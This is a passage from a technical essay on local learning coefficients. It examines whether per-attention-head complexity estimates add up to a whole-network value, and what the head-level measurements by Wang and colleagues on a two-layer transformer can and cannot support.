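Ji and colleagues show how this loss can arise from redundancy. Suppose the output is a + b − ab, the target is 1, and training has reached a = b = 1. The output is 1 if either weight equals 1, whatever the value of the other. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the error is −uv and the loss is u²v². Setting one weight to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero makes the output zero. The restricted values of 0 correctly reflect that neither weight has to be precise as long as the other stays at 1, but they don't reflect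 the requirement that at least one of the two equal 1.

The rules can agree even when the minimum is singular. In the linear network with widths 2, 2, 2 and a rank-1 target, the shared direction and the idle block cancel, so the restricted, marginal and Shapley values of each matrix are all 1.

### Whether any of these numbers is a share

The best argument for using restricted values alone is that they do not need to be shares of the whole-model value. Wang and colleagues interpret an attention head's restricted value as the information needed to specify weights in the head that achieve a given relative improvement in the loss. This interpretation makes sense for one head at a time, and the value does not depend on how anyone divides the rest of the network. Estimating it takes a single run, and comparing two heads, or one head at two stages of training, requires no total. Wang and colleagues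 are also more confident in the order of their estimates than in the values themselves. The order is enough for many comparisons, but dividing the total would require reliable values.

Chun argues that a layer's restricted value is also an upper bound on its contribution to the whole network. At a smooth minimum, none of the rules above assigns a component more than its restricted value. The bound fails at the origin of (ab)², where a can vary without changing the loss only while b is zero. Sometimes the choice of rule matters little. For the eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer, Ji and colleagues' joint estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum of the separate ones. Shapley values for those heads would therefore total 5.8 per cent less than the restricted values.

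A restricted value is still not a share of the whole-model value. In the network with output abx, for example, training imposes one condition, ab = 1. The whole-model value of 1/2 comes from that condition, which applies to a and b jointly, not to each separately. Assigning 1/4 to each parameter gives the right total, but measuring either one alone would not give 1/4.

The Shapley value of a component also depends on how the other components are divided, which a fair share should not. Suppose W₂ is split into ten components, one for each output, and any three of its rows are linearly independent. If W₁ joins when at most seven rows are free, the three or more frozen rows rule out any exchange, and W₁ adds 30. With eight, nine or ten rows free, it adds 28.5, 27 or 25.5 respectively. W₁ is equally likely to join at any of the eleven positions, so its Shapley value is now 29.18 instead of 27.75,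 although neither W₁ nor the network has changed. The restricted and marginal values of W₁ stay at 30 and 25.5, but neither kind of value sums to the whole across components.

Finally, a component's share of complexity does not measure its importance, though readers are likely to confuse the two. Ji and colleagues give a one-weight example in which the output has mean sθ and unit variance, with θ trained to 1. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for every positive s. Setting θ to zero changes the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of s²/2, which can be made arbitrarily small or large by choosing s. Two components with equal restricted, marginal and Shapley values can therefore differ by any factor in how much the network's output depends on them.

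## What measurements of single attention heads can support

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used local learning coefficients restricted to single attention heads to track how a small language model develops. Most of their conclusions do not require these values to sum to the whole network's coefficient, but some further conclusions that readers might draw from the same curves do.

### Sixteen heads and their curves

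The model has two layers of eight heads each and was trained for 50,000 steps on a filtered subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. Wang and colleagues label each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. In the first layer, heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend mainly to the previous token, and 0:5 attends mainly to the current one. In the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. When a token appears a second time, they attend to whatever followed it the first time, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. The other eleven heads in the model are multigram heads, which help predict memorised sequences such as "Chamber of Commerce", including some with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

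To find out what a head does, Wang and colleagues ablate it by replacing its output with its average over the data. They take the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most, out of 100,000 text samples, and use a program to match each one against templates for repeated phrases, brackets and memorised sequences. They label the head with the kind of pattern that explains the most tokens, even if it explains only a minority. The labels fit some heads much better than others. Heads 1:5 and 0:7 are both labelled as closing brackets, but this explains 98 per cent of the tokens for head 1:5 and only 23 per cent for head 0:7.

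The heads' restricted values start out similar and then diverge. Heads of the same type tend to end at similar values, and their curves rise, peak and level off at similar times. Four clustering algorithms largely agreed on the groupings. In the second layer, two clusters separate the induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs, one of which is the two heads that specialise in brackets and similar constructions. The clusters match head types less closely in the first layer, where two clusters put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads.

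One training run gives only eight curves per layer, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual measures of cluster quality did not help. Two heads picked at random from eight would be the induction pair one time in 28. Their three additional training runs are a better test. Clusters fitted to the first run sorted most heads of the other runs correctly, although two of the four runs developed only one induction head and one previous-token head. There were a few errors, such as a previous-token head in one run that was assigned to the current-token cluster.

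The multigram heads with higher final restricted values also memorised more distinct patterns. Wang and colleagues counted the patterns by the same ablation procedure, so the count and the restricted value both describe a head while the rest of the network stays as trained. If either of two heads can handle a pattern without the other, ablating one hardly raises the loss, and the pattern may be missing from both counts. The correlation therefore supports reading a restricted value as the complexity of a head within the rest of the trained network, but it does not test whether the values of several heads sum to the value for those heads together.

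As a further check, Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of ablation, replacing a head's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on a different text. The last kind gave nearly the same ranking of the heads at the end of training as the restricted values did. They also trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

### The whole-model curve for the same run

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues had already estimated the whole model's local learning coefficient throughout this training run in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They smoothed the curve and divided training into five stages, placing a boundary wherever the curve levelled off.

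| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in whole-model value | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

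The loss falls in every stage, and in LM3 the whole model's local learning coefficient falls too. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this second fall "may be related to interaction between heads" and leave it for further study. If they are right, the explanation lies in the difference between the whole model's coefficient and the sum of its components' coefficients, which no single head's curve would show.

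The sixteen heads hold only 16 per cent of the model's weights. To compare the sum for a complete partition with this curve, we would have to add a restricted value for the remaining weights to the sixteen head values.

The sampler settings also differ between the two papers. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 and 20 chains, while Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 200 and four chains. By the quadratic formula, a direction contributes 1/4 to the estimate at a curvature of 4.6 under the first settings and 6.7 under the second. A very weakly curved direction contributes about 45 per cent more under the first. Combining the head values from one paper with the whole-model value from the other would therefore make the gap look too small. (The sampling step that Hoogland and colleagues write down also pulls the weights back only half as strongly as their stated density implies,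 so anyone repeating the measurement should check the code as well as the formula.)

Wang and colleagues re-estimated the whole-model curve with nβ = 30, which makes a fair comparison possible in principle. When they measured the loss on several kinds of text, the fall in LM3 flattened out on some and came earlier on the others, between about 5,500 and 8,000 steps. They attribute these shifts more to the new settings than to the texts. The choice of settings can therefore affect a fall as small as 1.57. The comparison would need one more run per checkpoint, for all the weights outside the heads. The paper and its appendices report neither such a run nor the sum of the sixteen head values.

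Using the same sampler settings for one head and the whole network would not guarantee equally accurate estimates. Both papers use a step size of 0.001. In an exactly quadratic loss with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, steps of this size diverge along any direction with a curvature above about 127. The largest Hessian eigenvalue that Wang and colleagues found during training was about 5,000. If both numbers refer to the same average loss, the sampler must spend much of its time where the loss is far from quadratic. The proof that an estimated gap cannot be negative would then not apply to these measurements. The problem is likely to be worse for the whole network than for one head, because the head's largest curvature is no greater than the network's.

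### Which conclusions need the values to add up

Researchers can cluster heads by comparing their curves, and date a change in one head by a peak or bend in its curve, without using a total. The results of both methods can hold even if the estimates are substantially too high or too low. For example, one of the four clustering algorithms compares only the shapes of the curves, so it would give the same clusters if every estimate for a head were too low by the same percentage.

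To say that a head holds a tenth of the model's complexity, by contrast, one needs a total, and also one of the rules for dividing it. A claim that the whole-model value changed because a certain head changed needs almost as much. For a complete partition, the definition of the gap gives

change in the whole-model value = sum of the changes in the restricted values − change in the gap.

If no restricted value had changed during LM3, the gap would have grown by 1.57, which at a smooth minimum would correspond to about three new shared directions. If the multigram heads' values had instead fallen by 5 in total, rises in other components or a shrinking gap would have had to offset 3.43 of that fall.

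In all the additional runs, the restricted values of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2, but in some of them the whole-model value does not fall at that point. The fall in the heads' values therefore can't by itself explain why the whole-model value falls in some runs and not in others. Something must offset it in the runs where the whole-model value does not fall, and the published curves don't show whether it is the other heads, the weights outside the heads or the gap. Hoogland and colleagues found that the whole-model value fell in all five of their own runs, so the sampler's settings may also play a part.

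Estimates can put the values in the right order and still give the wrong gap. Suppose two heads each have a true value of 10 and their true joint value is 20, so there is no gap. Estimates of 8, 8 and 13 would preserve the order but give an apparent gap of 3.

In the closest published test of whether heads' local learning coefficients add, Ji and colleagues jointly estimated the coefficient for the heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B. The joint estimate was only slightly below the sum of the separate estimates. This is some evidence that the coefficients roughly add for heads in the same layer, but weaker evidence for heads in different layers, where one head's output can be part of another's input.

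### Curves that move apart

The relation between two components A and B can be tested with three runs at each checkpoint: one for A, one for B, and one in which both are free and everything else stays frozen. The result is the gap for the pair,

λ(A) + λ(B) − λ(A and B together).

At a smooth minimum, this lies between zero and the smaller of the two separate values. It equals the smaller value if one component can reproduce every output change that the other can make.

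A network with three weights shows how the test distinguishes explanations that produce similar curves. Its output is (a + bc)x and its target is x, so the loss is zero wherever a + bc = 1. These settings form a smooth surface, and the whole model's local learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on it. Suppose training drifts along the surface through the three points in the table.

| (a, b, c) | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Sum | Whole | Gap for the pair b, c |
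|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

From the first row to the last, two of the three values rise and the sum triples, while the whole-model value stays the same. Someone who saw only the component curves might conclude that the network had become more complex. In fact it computes the same function throughout, and at the end all three weights can make the same change to the output. The joint value of b and c is 1/2 in every row, so their separate rises appear entirely as an increase in the pair's gap. If the two weights had come to control separate outputs instead, their joint value would have risen with them. (The gap is negative in the first row because the pair's loss there, with a frozen at 1, is (bc)², which is singular at the origin even though the whole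 network's minimum is smooth.)

Only c changes between the first row and the second, but the value measured for b rises because b affects the output when c is frozen at 1 and not when c is frozen at 0. Similarly, a head's curve can bend because of a change in another head that the measurement holds frozen. The pair's gap rises by exactly as much as the value measured for b, so a rise in the gap is a sign that this may have happened, though it does not show which of the two weights changed.

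To find out whether the head or its surroundings caused the change, one can build a hybrid network that takes the head's weights from the later checkpoint and everything else from the earlier one. If the head's restricted value in the hybrid is still the old one, its surroundings caused the change. Here b is 0 at both checkpoints, so the hybrid is identical to the first network and the restricted value of b is still 0. Ji and colleagues used hybrids of Pythia-1B in a similar way to study the source of changes in curvature. However, a hybrid may be far from any minimum, and the restricted value then means little.

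The whole-model value can also fall while every head's value stays the same. Take two heads of size 32 in the same layer whose attention patterns gradually become identical on the training data. As calculated earlier, this creates 2,048 directions that the two heads share. Each head's restricted value is unchanged, but their joint value and the whole-model value both fall by 1,024, and the gap for the pair rises from 0 to 1,024. Sampled estimates would change gradually, because nearly shared directions lower the joint estimate before the patterns match exactly.

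Before looking for such a pair, it makes sense to measure the weights outside the heads, because the fall may have happened there. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on linear regression problems. Its whole-model value fell by 12.3 in one stage and 44.1 in the next, while many weights of its final normalisation layer went to zero. A normalisation weight of zero stops one entry of the residual stream from reaching the final matrix. Earlier weights that affected the output only through that entry then no longer affect the output, so the restricted values of their own components fall too. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse of the normalisation weights, which requires no new shared direction, explains part of the fall.

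Sixteen heads form 120 pairs, so testing every pair at many checkpoints would take a lot of compute. Pairwise tests would also miss directions that require three or more heads at once. One can start with larger groups, such as all first-layer heads as A and all second-layer heads as B, and subdivide them only if the gap between the groups changes.

Measurements during training are further complicated because the weights are rarely at a minimum. In directions with no curvature, a leftover gradient g lowers an estimate by (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, or 4.5‖g‖² at the settings of Wang and colleagues. The squared length of the gradient for two heads together is the sum of the squared lengths for each, so this error cancels in the gap for the pair if no curvature in the loss links the two heads. The error from directions in which the loss falls only when both heads move, as at a saddle point, does not cancel.

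### The two induction heads

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly the same restricted value on the training text. When Wang and colleagues instead used the model's average loss on code from GitHub, the value of 1:6 was clearly higher. They predicted from this that 1:6 specialises in the repeated patterns of code, and ablation supported the prediction. The tokens whose loss rises most without 1:6 tend to involve punctuation and syntax more than those whose loss rises most without 1:7. This argument compares two heads under the same loss, so it does not depend on the components' values adding up to the network's.

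The code curves also suggest that the heads formed at different times. The curve for 1:6 bends and peaks several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7. To check the timing, Wang and colleagues used the model's in-context learning score, which is its average loss at the 500th token of a text minus its average loss at the 50th. The score drops when the model learns to make better use of earlier text. When either head is ablated, the drop coincides with the peak in the other head's curve. This is good evidence that a turning point in a head's curve can show when that head's behavior changed.

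Wang and colleagues then freed both heads at once and measured the pair. The joint curve turns when the ordinary score, measured with neither head ablated, stops dropping. They therefore plotted all three quantities that the test needs, on the same data, but they discuss only when the curves turn. They do not give the heights as numbers or calculate the difference, so whether the two heads share directions remains open. The difference in timing cannot answer this, because two heads that form at different times may still end up able to compensate for each other.

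Code is also an awkward choice because the model trained on a mixture of texts, so its weights need not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone. Changing both heads together might lower that loss, which would make the pair's gap look too large. A better test would use the training text. If each head has the value v there, the joint value at a smooth minimum must lie between v and 2v. A joint value near 2v would mean that the heads constrain the output independently, despite their similar roles, while one near v would mean that either head can make almost any change to the output that the other can.

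Such a test would still leave the previous-token heads frozen. An induction head relies on them to find the right place in the text, but a direction it shares with one of them would not appear in the gap for the two induction heads.

### A circuit across the two layers

Wang and colleagues also used restricted values to find what they call a multigram circuit. They propose that until about the end of LM3, the multigram heads in both layers memorise simple sequences separately. In their account, the five in the first layer then forget some of these sequences and begin to pass information to the six in the second layer, which learn more complex patterns, such as nested brackets.

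The first hint came from another change of loss, in which Wang and colleagues measured how closely the two-layer model's predictions matched those of a one-layer transformer they had trained. The restricted values for this loss should reflect the simple sequences a single layer can learn. During LM3, these values begin to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer, while they rise for those in the second.

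Other methods supported the idea. During LM4, the second layer's multigram heads came to read more strongly from the directions of the residual stream that the first layer's multigram heads write to. Wang and colleagues also removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution from only the input of 1:5, the bracket head. Late in training this raised the loss on nested brackets, while the effect on simple brackets was small by the end. At 8,500 steps, ablating head 0:0 affected phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training head 1:0 had taken over this role.

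The evidence for the circuit comes mainly from these interventions, and none of them requires the values to add up. Showing that the first layer's complexity moved to the second would take more evidence. The first-layer values are measured with the second layer frozen at each checkpoint, so they could fall because the second layer changed between checkpoints, just as the value of b rose when only c changed. The ablation results do not rule this out, because the effect of removing a head also depends on the rest of the network.

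Measuring the two groups separately and together, at 8,500 steps and again at the end, would narrow this down. Suppose the first group's value falls by 3. The first group's curve would look the same in each of the following three cases. If the joint value also falls by 3 and the second group's value is unchanged, the first group accounts for the loss of complexity. If neither the joint value nor the second group's value changes, the first group has only lost control over outputs that the second could already change. If the second group's value rises by 3 and the joint value stays the same, the results are consistent with a transfer between the layers.

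The gap itself would not confirm or refute the circuit. In a network with outputs ax and abx, trained to a = b = 1, the weight b acts on the output of a. The gap is still zero, because changing a always alters the first output and no change in b can undo that. If abx were the only output, the same connection would give a gap of 1/2. First-layer heads in a transformer write to a residual stream that the final matrix also reads directly, which is closer to the network with two outputs. Heads can therefore work in series without sharing any direction, and heads that share many directions may be doing the same job in parallel.
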